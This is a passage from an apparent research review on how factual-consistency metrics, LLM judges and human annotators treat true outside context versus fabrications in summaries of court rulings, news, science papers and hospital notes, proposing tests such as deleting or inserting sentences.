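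The length of the rulings may also lower scores. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six metrics on long documents, including judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They rewrote summaries without changing the meaning, which should not change a good metric's score. On the legal summaries, AlignScore dropped sharply when they paraphrased or shortened the text. MiniCheck was the steadiest but had trouble with negations that left the meaning intact. The metrics also became less reliable for sentences that resemble many parts of the source. A sentence in a court release that condenses twenty pages of reasoning probably resembles many parts of the ruling, so a metric may well give it a low score even though the ruling supports it.

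Plain wording can also lower a score. *Know Your Audience* (2024), a study of plain-language summaries of research papers, compared two automatic scores on 120 generated summaries. Reviewers had found hallucinated content in 22 of them, counting correct outside information as one type of hallucination. Neither score differed significantly between the 22 and the rest, but both were higher for summaries whose language stayed close to the original, so the simpler versions scored worse. A court release both adds context and uses plainer wording for lay readers, which makes it harder to attribute a low score to the added context. The group of 22 was small and included errors as well as correct additions, so the study can't rule out a modest effect of additions.

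### What the LLM judge was told

Nagl and colleagues regard their LLM judge and the human evaluation as a partial remedy, because both should be better at telling contradictions from harmless background. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated each release for factual correctness, completeness, clarity, structure and how it compared with the court's own release. The total score is the average of the five ratings.

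Their evidence is a Spearman correlation of −0.939 between the judge's total scores and the human ranks of the ten systems. Spearman correlation measures how closely two orderings match, and here −1 would mean perfect agreement, because a good release has a high score and a low rank number. The printed tables give −0.99 or −0.95, depending on which set of mean ranks one uses. By all three figures, the judge and the annotators agree closely about which systems are better.

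The judge and the humans agreed on overall quality, though, across systems that differed enormously, and almost any measure that recognises competent writing would have done well. The judge's ratings for factual correctness correlate with the human ranks at −0.96, but so do its ratings for clarity, which have nothing to do with whether the ruling supports a statement. Such a strong correlation is therefore no evidence that the judge handles added context sensibly.

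The prompt gives the judge no rule for handling added context. Under factual correctness, the judge rates how accurately the release reflects the facts in the ruling. The sentence about the growing number of beekeepers adds a fact that isn't in the beehive judgment, without misreporting anything that is. The judge could deduct points for such a sentence or let it pass, and could decide differently from one release to the next.

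The judge is also given the court's release. If that release mentions the beekeepers, the judge may treat a system's sentence about them as confirmed. It would have no such confirmation for a true fact that the release leaves out. The judge may therefore accept only the additions that the court also made. We don't know whether this happens, and the judge never scored the courts' own releases.

### Prompts written with the answer in view

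The systems may have received some outside facts along with their instructions. Nagl and colleagues wanted each generated release to match the court's in length, audience and topics, so they gave Claude the ruling and the official release and asked it to work out a specific, detailed prompt that could have produced that release. Each system then received this prompt and the ruling.

Suppose the court's release on the beehive case announces that a similar appeal will be heard on 4 March. A detailed prompt might tell the writer to mention that hearing and its date. GPT-4o would then include the date, and an annotator who couldn't find it in the ruling would record absent information, even though the model hadn't invented it. This is only a possibility, since the paper reports no check of the prompts for outside facts. If it happened often, some of the information in GPT-4o's nine releases came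 from the press offices.

Readers can easily check this by searching the prompts, which are part of the dataset, for names, dates and numbers that occur in the court's release but not in the ruling. They could also generate the releases again with one generic prompt for every case, which Nagl and colleagues recommend trying. If a system's rate of information absent from the ruling then falls, the original prompts were supplying the facts that disappeared. This is especially clear if the court had also used those facts. If the rate stays the same, the system was adding the information on its own.

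### Scoring the courts' releases

The simplest test of the main claim is to fill in the missing row of the table. *SEAHORSE* (2023), a set of 96,000 human-rated summaries in six languages, sets a precedent by treating the human-written reference summaries as one more system. Raters found 54% of those references fully attributable to their articles, compared with 69% of the summaries from one fine-tuned model.

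If the courts' releases score above every system's on QAGS, added context can't be lowering their scores enough to spoil the ranking, and the concern is mostly theoretical. If they score below GPT-4o's, QAGS has ranked the best releases too low, and added context and plain wording are both possible causes. To score the courts' releases with the LLM judge, a tester has to remove the reference release and the comparison criterion from the prompt, because the judge would otherwise compare a text with itself. The tester then has to rescore the systems' releases with the same shortened prompt.

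### Deleting the additions

Deletion gets closer to the cause, because the rest of the release stays the same. It works like this:

1. Label every sentence of a release, using outside evidence to identify the true additions.
2. Delete the true additions and repair any sentence that no longer makes sense without them.
3. Score the shortened release with the same metric.
4. Go back to the original, delete the same number of supported sentences instead, and score that version too.

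For a perfect source-only metric, the result follows from arithmetic. If a release has n sentences, of which s are supported and t are true additions, deleting the additions raises its score from s/n to s/(n − t). Deleting Release A's four true additions raises its score from 0.6 to 6/6, or 1.0. Release B has no true additions and stays at 0.8, so Release A moves from below Release B to above it.

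A real metric will rarely match this. If deleting the additions raised Release A's score from 0.6 to nearly 1.0, added context would explain nearly all of its low score. If the score rose only from 0.45 to 0.48, most of the loss must come from something else, such as the German text or the length of the ruling. The version with four supported sentences missing should fall to 2/6, or 0.33. If its score rises too, the metric gives shorter texts higher scores, and the gain from deleting the additions is little evidence that added context lowered the score.

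Deleting a fabrication also raises a source-only score. Without the made-up quotation, Release B's score would rise from 0.8 to 8/9, or about 0.89. The test therefore measures how much additions lower the score, and the labels from step 1 are needed to determine whether they should have lowered it.

With QAGS, the tester should generate the questions once, from the original release, and then remove those about the deleted sentences, because a new set of questions could change the score by itself. Five questions per release are also too few, since seeing the effect of one sentence requires at least one question about each sentence.

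### Inserting a sentence

Insertion avoids the slow work of labelling because the tester adds one sentence whose status is already known, then checks how the score changes. This makes it practical to run on all 1,045 test releases.

Inserting one sentence of context is not enough to test whether context lowers a score, because many metrics respond to text that should make no difference. Ramprasad and Wallace appended phrases without factual content, such as "the document discusses", to summaries. This raised the scores of several metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as when people corrected real errors. In one example, adding an empty sentence raised the AlignScore of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date from 0.33 to 0.76. Adding random sentences from the source also raised the scores of most metrics disproportionately. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, was much less susceptible to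 these additions.

The test therefore needs several insertions, each made separately. The expected scores below assume a release of ten supported sentences and a perfect source-only metric.

| Inserted sentence | Example | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| True, absent from the ruling | The number of beekeepers in the city has doubled in ten years. | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| False, absent from the ruling | The number of beekeepers in the city has halved in ten years. | 10/11 = 0.91 |
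| Copied from the ruling | The regional court ruled for the landlord in 2022. | 11/11 = 1.0 |
| Contradicts the ruling | The regional court ruled for the landlord in 2021. | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| No factual content | The document discusses the following. | No change |

If the true, false and contradictory sentences all lower the score by about the same amount, the metric is doing source-only scoring and penalises useful context as heavily as errors. If the contradiction lowers the score more than the true sentence does, the metric already penalises additions less than the theory suggests. If none of the sentences changes the score, not even the contradiction, the metric doesn't work on this material. FactCC may well fail in this way on German rulings, in which case testing how it treats additions would be pointless.

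An LLM judge may lower the score less for the true sentence than for the false one, which would suggest it is using information from its training. The test is worth repeating with the definition of an appeal on points of law. If the judge accepts the definition but rejects the beekeeper figure, its scores partly reflect how well known a fact is.

### Changing the metric

To find out how much of the loss comes from the text being in German, a tester can switch to a metric that researchers have checked on German summaries. In *German also Hallucinates! Inconsistency Detection in News Summaries with the Absinth Dataset*, Mascarell, Chalumattu and Rios (2024) had native speakers label 4,314 pairs of news articles and summary sentences. The labels distinguish sentences that contradict the article from sentences that add to it. To get more examples of additions, the three also had GPT-4 insert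 information on the article's topic that the article didn't contain.

An older multilingual model, mBERT, learned these labels quite well. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right, was 0.78 for additions and 0.56 for contradictions. The higher score for additions is useful here because the aim is to identify sentences that are merely absent from the source. However, all the articles came from one Swiss news outlet and were mostly short and informal. Court rulings are longer and more complex, and Mascarell and colleagues warn that models trained on these articles may do worse on such texts.

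*SEAHORSE* also includes German, and a metric trained on its ratings predicted the raters' attribution judgments better than a multilingual NLI model did (AUC 0.85 against 0.78). The metric accepts at most 2,048 tokens. The raters judged attribution with one yes-or-no question about the whole summary, so a single added date is enough for a "no".

Translation is another way to score summaries in other languages, and *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation* (2023) describes two versions of it. The first is to translate the document and summary into English and apply an English metric, but this is slow and translation errors can affect the score. The second is to label English examples with English metrics, translate those examples into the target language, and train a classifier on them. This is faster once the classifier is trained, but it reproduces the English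 metrics' errors, including any harshness towards additions.

EU law allows a cleaner comparison. Rataj, Steffes and colleagues' *CJEUSumm* contains 26,218 pairs of decisions and press releases from the Court of Justice of the European Union, many of them available in up to 23 languages. A tester can score the same decision and release in English and in German with the same metric. Barring differences in translation, both versions contain the same additions, so a lower German score must come from how the metric handles German. If the releases score poorly even in English, language can't be the whole explanation. Rataj and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models summarize these decisions and saw no substantial faithfulness problems. They call their inspection anecdotal, and it is too informal to count as a test.

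The length of the rulings needs separate treatment. Mujahid and colleagues use a method that never shows the metric the whole document. For each summary sentence, a program finds the K most similar sentences in the source and takes each one together with its neighbours as a short passage. If M is the metric, s a summary sentence and p₁ to p_K the passages, then

score(s) = the highest of M(s, p₁), …, M(s, p_K),

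and the release's score is the average over its sentences. Supported sentences should gain from this if the metric had previously missed the relevant page. A true addition should stay low, because there is no relevant page to find. A tester who sees only supported sentences improve has learned that length was part of the problem. One risk comes from taking the highest score, since every extra passage gives the metric another chance to see support where there is none. Running the insertion test again with this method would show whether that happens.

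### Adding the missing case documents

The last test keeps the release the same and changes the source. A press officer often takes added facts from other papers in the same case, and a metric can count those facts as supported only if the source includes those papers. For Release A, the tester could add the earlier court order that rejected the landlord's emergency application. The sentence about the rejected application would then be supported, and the score would rise from 0.6 to 0.7. Adding the court's hearing list would raise it to 0.8. The definition would still need a statute or textbook, and the beekeeper figure would need the city's register, none of which are case documents.

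If the score rises steadily as the tester adds case documents to the source, the release was scoring low because the source was incomplete. A sentence that remains unsupported after all the case documents have been added may draw on general knowledge or be invented. A longer source can also change the score for reasons unrelated to its contents, so the tester should also score the release against the ruling plus an unrelated order of similar length. Any rise that also appears in this test is an artefact of the added length.

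## How often added information is true, in human and machine summaries

Whether added context should lower a score depends on how much of it is true. Suppose the sources support 70 of the 100 statements in a batch of summaries. If two of the other 30 are true, a scorer who treats all 30 as errors is nearly right. If 15 are true, half of the statements the scorer penalizes are accurate.

Reviewers in *Know Your Audience* sorted the hallucinations in generated research summaries into correct additions, incorrect additions and reversed findings. Five were reversed findings. A correct addition is less risky than a reversed finding, and an editor needs less expertise to deal with it.

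Two studies of BBC summaries checked whether machine-written additions were true. One study counted about 6% as true, and the other about 51%. Neither study checked the additions that people wrote.

### Whole sentences

Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles from XSum and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by language models. Three trained annotators marked the words in each summary that the article did not support. A summary counted as containing unsupported material only if all three marked the same word.

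By this count, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained unsupported material, and 73.1% contained extrinsic material. The figure for unsupported material in the models' summaries ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%, so the journalists look no better on this measure. Part of the journalists' figure arises because XSum removes the first sentence from each article and uses it as the summary. Intrinsic errors, which misuse the article's own material, appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' summaries and 16.9% to 19.9% of the models'.

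In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the machine summaries with unsupported material were true. The first two columns of figures below are percentages of all 500 summaries by each model. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Model | Extrinsic material | Extrinsic material, and true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen (recurrent network that can copy words) | 63.3% | 2.2% | 3% |
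| TConvS2S (convolutional network) | 71.5% | 5.0% | 7% |
| TranS2S (transformer trained from scratch) | 68.1% | 3.4% | 5% |
| BertS2S (transformer that starts from BERT) | 64.1% | 6.6% | 10% |

Across all four models, about 94% of the summaries with extrinsic material failed the check, which agrees with the paper's statement that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. For BertS2S alone, the figure is just under 90%. The paper's 6.6% figure for BertS2S's true additions is a percentage of all the model's summaries, including those that added nothing.

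A summary passed only if all three annotators called it true. They agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was between 0.88 and 0.91), so this rule probably excluded few true summaries. Judging the whole sentence was a stricter requirement, because a single error such as "Zac Goldwin" made a summary fail even if it also added true information.

The study left the journalists' summaries out of this round because they were "presumably factual". That is a reasonable guess about the opening sentence of a BBC article, but it means the study didn't measure how often human additions are true. It therefore can't show that they are true more often than machine additions, even if that seems likely.

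Maynez and colleagues also ran an NLI model on the summaries. It labelled 47.2% of the journalists' summaries neutral, compared with 34.4% to 39.8% of the models'. The researchers attribute this to journalists adding colour and valid background. The difference is consistent with that explanation, but neutral labels also cover fabrications. The exact percentages may also be unreliable, because the NLI model was trained on pairs of single sentences and labelled 20% of the journalists' summaries as contradictions, while the annotators found intrinsic errors of any kind in only 7.4%.

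### Names, dates and numbers

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung extracted 2,838 entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers, from 800 summaries of BBC articles generated by BART, a pretrained language model. Two of the researchers and three graduate students checked whether the article supported each entity and, if it did not, searched online.

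| Entities in BART's summaries | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Absent from the article, true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Absent from the article, false or unconfirmed | 421 | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

About 30% of the entities were absent from the article, and 51% of those were true. The paper describes this as more than half, but "about half" is safer because true entities outnumber false ones by only 20, and the true share drops to 48% if the 55 misused entities also count as hallucinations.

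One article refers to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary expands this to European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The title would probably help a reader outside Brussels. In another summary, BART wrongly named a café "Waverley".

BART seems to have learned many of its true additions from other BBC articles. Cao and colleagues trained one model to fill in missing entities in BBC summaries and another to do the same in CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Many true additions were probable under the BBC model but improbable under the other. Where the difference was largest, the entity occurred an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar BBC training articles, compared with 0.77 in the ten most similar CNN and Daily Mail articles. A model that summarises rulings from an unfamiliar court may not have this advantage, so the 51% may not apply to it.

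The researchers also tried to separate true additions from false ones without looking anything up. For an entity e in a summary, they calculated two probabilities:

p_prior(e) = P(e | the rest of the summary)

p_post(e) = P(e | the rest of the summary, the source document)

False additions tended to have low values for both. True additions usually had a high p_post, even though the article did not state them. A classifier that used these values and whether the entity occurred in the article found 85% of the true additions. But only 61% of the entities it labelled as true additions were correct, which makes it too unreliable for measuring a truth rate.

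Cao and colleagues' classifier may still be useful in training. They penalised a model only for entities that the classifier labelled false, whereas Nan and colleagues' filter also removed correct names. The share of entities the classifier rated factual rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and true additions did not become rarer. The actual gain may be smaller, because the same classifier set the penalty and measured the improvement.

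### Why one study found 6% and the other 51%

The studies counted different things. If each added fact has a 51% chance of being true, independently of the others, a sentence with two added facts has a 26% chance of being entirely true. The chance falls to 13% with three added facts and 7% with four. Judging whole sentences could explain the entire difference, but only if the typical sentence contained about four added facts. Each annotator in the earlier study marked about one extrinsic passage per machine summary. Such a passage can contain several facts, but four is a lot for a one-sentence summary.

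Differences between the models probably explain some of the rest. Three of the four models in the earlier study had no pretraining on general text, and the fourth, BertS2S, had the highest share of true summaries. BART was also pretrained and was a stronger summariser, so one would expect its additions to be true more often.

The labels also differ. An entity count misses any false statement that contains no name, date or number. If a summary of the beehive judgment claimed that the tenant wept in court, Maynez and colleagues would have counted the sentence as false, but Cao and colleagues would have had no entity to label. Cao and colleagues also point out that when a summary missed the meaning of the article, the earlier annotators often marked all of it as unsupported, even names that appeared in the article.

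Cao and colleagues converted the earlier annotations into entity labels to test their classifier, but these labels don't allow a fair comparison of the two rates. The conversion treats an entity as false if it occurs in an extrinsic passage of a false summary and not in the article, so it also treats a correct year next to a wrong name as false. A fair comparison would require labeling the old summaries again, one entity at a time, and the result would still describe models from 2020 and earlier, which were far weaker than current ones.

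### What doctors know about their patients

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied the instructions patients receive when they leave hospital. Two sixth-year medical students checked 100 texts by doctors at a Boston hospital and 100 by language models. They found 286 unsupported or contradicted items in the doctors' texts and 114 in the models'. Only 15 of the doctors' items and 7 of the models' contradicted the source.

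The figure of 114 combines five systems that behaved very differently. Each wrote summaries for the same 20 cases.

| Writer | Texts | Marked items | Items per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100 | 286 | 2.86 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained on 100 doctors' texts | 20 | 52 | 2.60 |
| Llama 2 70B, trained on the same texts without the marked items | 20 | 31 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4, shown five doctors' texts | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
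| GPT-4, shown five texts without the marked items | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, shown no examples | 20 | 9 | 0.45 |

The doctors had treated the patients and could read their whole files. The students saw only one section of the notes, the "Brief Hospital Course", because reading everything would have taken too long. A doctor might have added something recorded elsewhere in the file, something nobody had written down, or a change made just before the patient went home. Hegselmann and colleagues say that such additions usually should not count as errors, and that the restricted source probably inflated the doctors' total. For example, the students marked 35 unsupported times in the doctors' texts and two in the generated ones.

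The rules allowed general medical knowledge and advice, such as a reminder to take medicines as prescribed, so the remaining additions are mostly details about a particular patient. Whether these are true depends more on the writer's access to information than on skill. A doctor who adds an appointment date has probably seen it in the file, but GPT-4 had only the hospital-course section, so any date it added would be a guess.

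Llama seems to have learned to add such details from the doctors, because it added fewer after the researchers removed the marked items from its training texts. In one made-up case, the version trained on the original texts told the patient to increase a diabetes drug to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose the notes did not support. Many genuine discharge instructions contain a similar sentence, but in those a doctor has decided on the dose.

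This makes it likely that the doctors' additions were true more often than the models', but nobody checked the 286 items against the full files. The researchers have published a version of the dataset with all the earlier notes, so someone could check many of them. The labels are also uncertain, because the students agreed on an average of only 1.55 of the 2.86 items per doctor's text before discussing their differences.

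### Reference summaries that score below machines

Human summaries can look careless if their writers add a lot of information and nobody checks whether it is true. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) compared GPT-4's summaries with human reference summaries on five tasks, with 50 documents each. Annotators found 151 sentences with hallucinations in the human summaries and 43 in GPT-4's. The researchers concluded that language models were more factually consistent and that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary.

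The reported percentages for each task imply that 107 of the human hallucinations and 17 of GPT-4's were extrinsic. Setting those aside leaves 44 for the human writers and 26 for GPT-4, so the gap shrinks from 108 to 18. Most of the gap therefore comes from statements that may have been true, but even if all of them were, the human writers would still have made more errors than GPT-4. Nearly all the extra human hallucinations came from two tasks, summarising groups of news articles and summarising code.

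Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, found a similar pattern in XL-Sum, another dataset of BBC articles. They compared its reference summaries with those of seven automatic systems on 6,370 short English articles, using GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. In one test, the judge listed the facts in a summary and checked each against the article. In the other, it wrote yes-or-no questions about the summary and answered them from both the summary and the article. The last column below gives results for a separate set of human news summaries, written to a higher standard.

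| Measure | XL-Sum references | Seven systems | Better human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts consistent with the article | 0.686 | 0.854–0.899 | 0.856 |
| Questions with the same answer from both texts | 0.620 | 0.788–0.831 | 0.761 |
| Questions the summary answers but the article does not | 0.181 | 0.071–0.110 | 0.130 |

The XL-Sum references came last on every measure. The better human summaries did about as well as the systems on the first measure, so the low scores reflect XL-Sum more than human writers in general. (The paper's text puts the improvement at about 0.23 on the first two measures, but its own figures give 0.17 and 0.14.) XL-Sum's references are the bold text on BBC pages, which journalists write to interest people in the article. When XL-Sum's creators reviewed a sample, 37.37% of the English summaries contained information that a reader could not infer from the article.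 The references are also short, averaging 21 words compared with 39 to 66 for the systems, so a single addition makes up a larger share of the text.

The last row of the table comes closest to counting additions, but it is noisy. TextRank copies two sentences from the article, so the article should answer every question about its summaries, yet the judge found no answer there to 9.6% of those questions. Around half of the references' 18.1% could therefore be measurement error. The study did not look for outside evidence, so it doesn't show how often the remaining additions are true.

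### Science news with and without outside evidence

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* challenges the conclusion that machines have overtaken human summarisers, and its factual checks did draw on outside evidence. Liu and colleagues compared human references with summaries by five models from 2026. They used four automatic methods that split a summary into small claims and look for support for each one. Normally the methods could use both the source document and the web. For comparison, the researchers ran them again with the source document alone and averaged the results:

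| Dataset (source-only scores) | Human | Average of five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum (Chinese novels) | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| SciNews (research papers) | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| DiverseSumm (groups of news articles) | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| VISTA (recorded science talks) | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| EurLexSum (EU legislation) | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

SciNews was the only dataset where the human summaries scored lower than those of all five models, which ranged from 0.724 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.752 for GPT-5.4. On the other datasets, the human summaries scored higher even without outside evidence, so source-only scoring does not always put human writers at a disadvantage.

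The reference summaries in *SciNews* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) are 41,872 news items written for a general audience. They come from Science X, a website where researchers and their institutions contribute news about their own papers. These writers can add information that isn't in the paper, such as background or their reasons for starting the project.

When the methods could also search the web, the human score on SciNews rose to about the level of the other datasets and above all five models. Liu and colleagues show this only in charts, without the exact scores, but for the order to reverse, web evidence must have raised the human score by at least 0.052 more than it raised the models' average. This is the best sign in any of these studies that outside sources support people's additions more often than machines' additions.

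### Do people explain while models invent?

Liu and colleagues put the reversal down to deliberate context from people and fabrication by models, but they did not test this explanation by sorting the unsupported claims into true and false ones. Their scores would allow a rough estimate. If s is the source-only score and b is the score with both kinds of evidence, then

share of unsupported claims that the web confirms = (b − s) / (1 − s).

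Suppose the human score on SciNews rose from 0.689 to 0.84 and the models' average from 0.741 to 0.78 (both final scores are invented). Web searches would have confirmed 49% of the unsupported human claims and 15% of the models' unsupported claims. Figures like these would fit the explanation. But the remaining claims would include contradictions of the paper and true statements that the search failed to confirm, as well as fabrications, so someone would have to read a sample to find out how much the models had invented.

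In the paper's case study, Liu and colleagues asked each of the five models to write an abstract of the paper and found eight errors. Six misreported something in the paper, for instance by naming the wrong agreement statistic or giving eight language measures instead of seven. The other two added details that the paper neither stated nor contradicted. Misreporting was more common than fabrication here, but there were only five abstracts, and the prompt forbade claims that went beyond the paper. The human text in the comparison was the paper's own abstract, so the case study can't show how people add context.

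The human and machine writers of the SciNews texts also had different tasks. The models were prompted to cover a paper's question, method, findings and significance, and to define technical terms where necessary, while the human writers were producing news. A model with the same assignment as the human writers and access to background material might add more true context, and a researcher told to stick to the paper would presumably add less. Some of the difference that the explanation attributes to whether the writer was a person or a machine may therefore come from their assignments.

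### Could a web search find the reference itself?

The SciNews references are online, so a search for evidence about one of their claims could return the article that made it. The claim would then count as confirmed whether or not it was true. Three of the four methods ran web searches, and one, FaStFact, also read full web pages. Liu and colleagues don't describe any step to exclude the published reference or copies of it.

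This would help human summaries more than machine ones, because a new summary by GPT-5.4 has no published copy that could confirm it, although the news article might support some of its statements. The human recovery on SciNews could therefore come from accurate background, from checking articles against their own published copies, or from both.

To find out, a tester would have to exclude every page that closely matches the reference and rerun the check. Blocking only Science X would not be enough, because a university may publish the same text on its own website. If the human score stayed above the models', the articles' own text could not explain the recovery.

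To make sure that no model had seen the reference summaries in training, Liu and colleagues paid people to write 120 new ones, 24 for each dataset. The writers could consult Wikipedia, books and academic papers but not AI tools. Human raters, who could also consult outside sources, scored faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the new SciNews summaries an average of 0.45 points more than the models' summaries. For the original references on the same 24 papers, the advantage was 0.37 points. People's advantage in these ratings therefore doesn't depend on their summaries being online.

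The ratings don't show how many additions were true, however, and the researchers did not run the automatic checks on the new summaries. Running them would take little work, at least before anyone publishes the summaries online. If the new summaries' scores also rose more than the models' when web evidence was available, accurate background would be the likelier explanation.

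## Labelling additions: categories, instructions and agreement between annotators

If annotators can answer only yes or no to "Does the judgment support this?", they have to answer "no" both for a correct legal definition that the judgment doesn't contain and for an invented quotation. Anyone who later wants to count the errors among the "no" answers has to reread all of those sentences.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used finer labels on summaries by ten language models, and its results include differences that a yes/no label would not show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-7B each have at least one suspected hallucination of any kind in 84% of their summaries, but harmful ones appear in 49% of Claude's and 70% of Qwen's. GPT-3.5-Turbo has the lowest rate overall, while GPT-4o has the lowest rate of harmful hallucinations.

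The percentages imply only 61 summaries per model, so the change at the top depends on two or three summaries, while Claude and Qwen differ by 13. All the rates are unusually high because Bao and colleagues deliberately picked passages whose summaries the automatic detectors disagreed about.

### Additions that a reader welcomes

Bao and colleagues call a summary "consistent" if the passage supports all of it. They divide everything else into these categories:

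| Label | Meaning | Example (passage → summary) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Clearly not in the passage, but knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader accepts or welcomes it | President Biden visited Japan → Joe Biden was in Japan |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | Late by 2 hours 45 minutes → late by almost 3 hours |
| Unwanted, intrinsic | The passage contradicts it | I ate the pizza → I tossed away the pizza |
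| Unwanted, extrinsic | Neither supported by the passage, nor inferable from it, nor factual | I ordered a pizza → the pizza is yummy |

"Benign" is close to "true addition", but it covers both whether a statement is true and whether the reader welcomes it. A newspaper reader may welcome a sentence explaining what an appeal on points of law is, while a lawyer skips it, though the sentence is equally true for both. One of the paper's benign examples turns "I ate a lot for lunch" into "Overeating causes obesity", which is true but which few people would welcome.

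The annotators did not always apply the labels consistently. One passage names the director and screenwriters of *Finding Dory* without saying that it is a film. A summary calls it a film, and the annotators labelled this addition benign because general knowledge confirms it. Another passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases in China and elsewhere by 22 February 2020. A summary calls them cases of "the disease", and the annotators labelled this addition unwanted because the passage never mentions a disease. But outside evidence confirms that these were cases of COVID-19, so by the paper's definition this addition should be benign too.

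Most of the eleven annotators were experts in detecting hallucinations, but a trial run on 30 summaries showed that they lacked the vocabulary for many passages about European sport. Bao and colleagues removed the passages that caused trouble, which isn't an option for someone who has to score court releases about tax law.

Two annotators labelled each summary, and most summaries had a third. They first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements, though they could keep their original view. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. After the first round it was sometimes as low as 0. After the discussions it was much higher:

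| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent / unwanted | 0.748 |
| Consistent or benign / unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign / questionable / unwanted | 0.58 |

None of these figures shows how reliably the annotators could tell a true addition ("benign") from a supported statement ("consistent"), which is the distinction that matters most here. The first figure leaves out benign summaries, and the other two merge them with consistent ones. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the two middle categories is low, but give no separate figure for either. The drop from 0.748 to 0.679 suggests that some annotators called a statement benign where others called it unwanted, since merging two labels removes any disagreement between them.

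### A decision tree for additions

Ding and colleagues object that "benign" and "questionable" are too subjective to apply consistently. Their alternative replaces the reader's reaction with a question about evidence. With D, E and s standing for the document, outside knowledge and the sentence as before, the annotator works through these questions:

1. Does s state a fact? If not, the label is No-Fact. An example is "would you like to learn more?"
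2. Does D entail s? If so, the sentence is Explicitly-Supported when every event, relation and state in it has an equivalent in D, and Implicitly-Supported otherwise.
3. Does D entail ¬s? If so, the label is Contradicting.
4. Do D and E together entail s? If so, the label is Out-Dependent. If not, it is Fabricated.

If a sentence has two plausible readings that lead to different labels, the annotator keeps both and marks the sentence Ambiguous. One summary says that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

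A summary sentence can look like an addition when the article supports it only implicitly. One article reports that Eugene got the 2021 athletics championships, and that Osaka got the 2007 championships "also" without a bidding process. A summary says that this was not the first time. The article doesn't say this directly, but readers can infer it without outside knowledge.

The Out-Dependent category corresponds exactly to a true addition. In the golf article about Jack Nicklaus's six green jackets, the annotator linked to a Wikipedia page about the Augusta National club, which explains what the jacket means. In another case, the summary says that the Booker Prize shortlist is from 2014, but the article says only that this is the prize's 46th year. The annotator needs both the article and a history of the prize, because the history alone doesn't show which year's shortlist the article is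 about.

The sentence about the number of beekeepers doubling is different, because an annotator can confirm it from the city's register without the judgment. The definition covers both kinds of addition, but they need different checks. For the Booker sentence, the annotator has to confirm both the outside fact and that it applies to this article. A release could attach an accurate fact about one court to a judgment by another.

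Ding and colleagues took their documents from *FaithBench* and relabelled some of the same summaries. They print these cases as examples of annotation errors:

| Claim in the summary | Labels in *FaithBench* | New label |
|---|---|---|
| The Booker shortlist is from 2014 (article: the prize's 46th year) | All annotators: consistent | Out-Dependent |
| A chemical plant's last explosion was in July 2013 (article: "another explosion" that month) | Two of three: questionable | Out-Dependent |
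| Turkey says a jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace (article: "its airspace") | All annotators: unwanted | Ambiguous |
| A golfer tied a record with two holes-in-one (article: the record was the day's total of five) | One of four: benign; two of four: questionable | Fabricated |

The first and last changes are clear improvements. The second is less convincing because the label requires outside knowledge to confirm that the July 2013 explosion was the most recent, and Ding and colleagues explain only that outside knowledge is needed to tell whether it was. The third is debatable because "its airspace" in a sentence about Turkey's complaint most naturally means Turkey's. Formal definitions make it easier to see what a disagreement is about, but people still have to interpret the sentence.

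### How common true additions were, and who missed them

The new dataset, VeriGray, contains 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Some summaries came with the documents, and Ding and colleagues generated others with GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-8B. The documents supported 74% of the sentences. Another 12% were Fabricated, 9% Out-Dependent and less than 1% Ambiguous. So outside evidence confirmed roughly four in ten of the sentences that the document neither supported nor contradicted. Such sentences appeared even though the prompt told the models to stick to the passage.

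In GPT-5's summaries, 6% of sentences were fabricated or contradicted the document, and 16% were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. A scorer who checked only the source document and treated both groups as unsupported would fault 22% of sentences, though almost three-quarters of those would not be clear errors.

Two graduate students in language processing produced the labels behind these percentages. They had to cite a reliable web page for every Out-Dependent label, and Ding and colleagues published copies of the pages with the data. For a fabricated or contradicting sentence, the students had to give evidence from the document and explain their reasoning. The annotation software rejected any final label that conflicted with the answers to the intermediate questions. One student then reviewed the other's work and could see the first label, so the two labels were not independent. The paper reports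 no agreement statistic. The definitions are clearer than those in *FaithBench*, but nobody has shown that they lead to better agreement.

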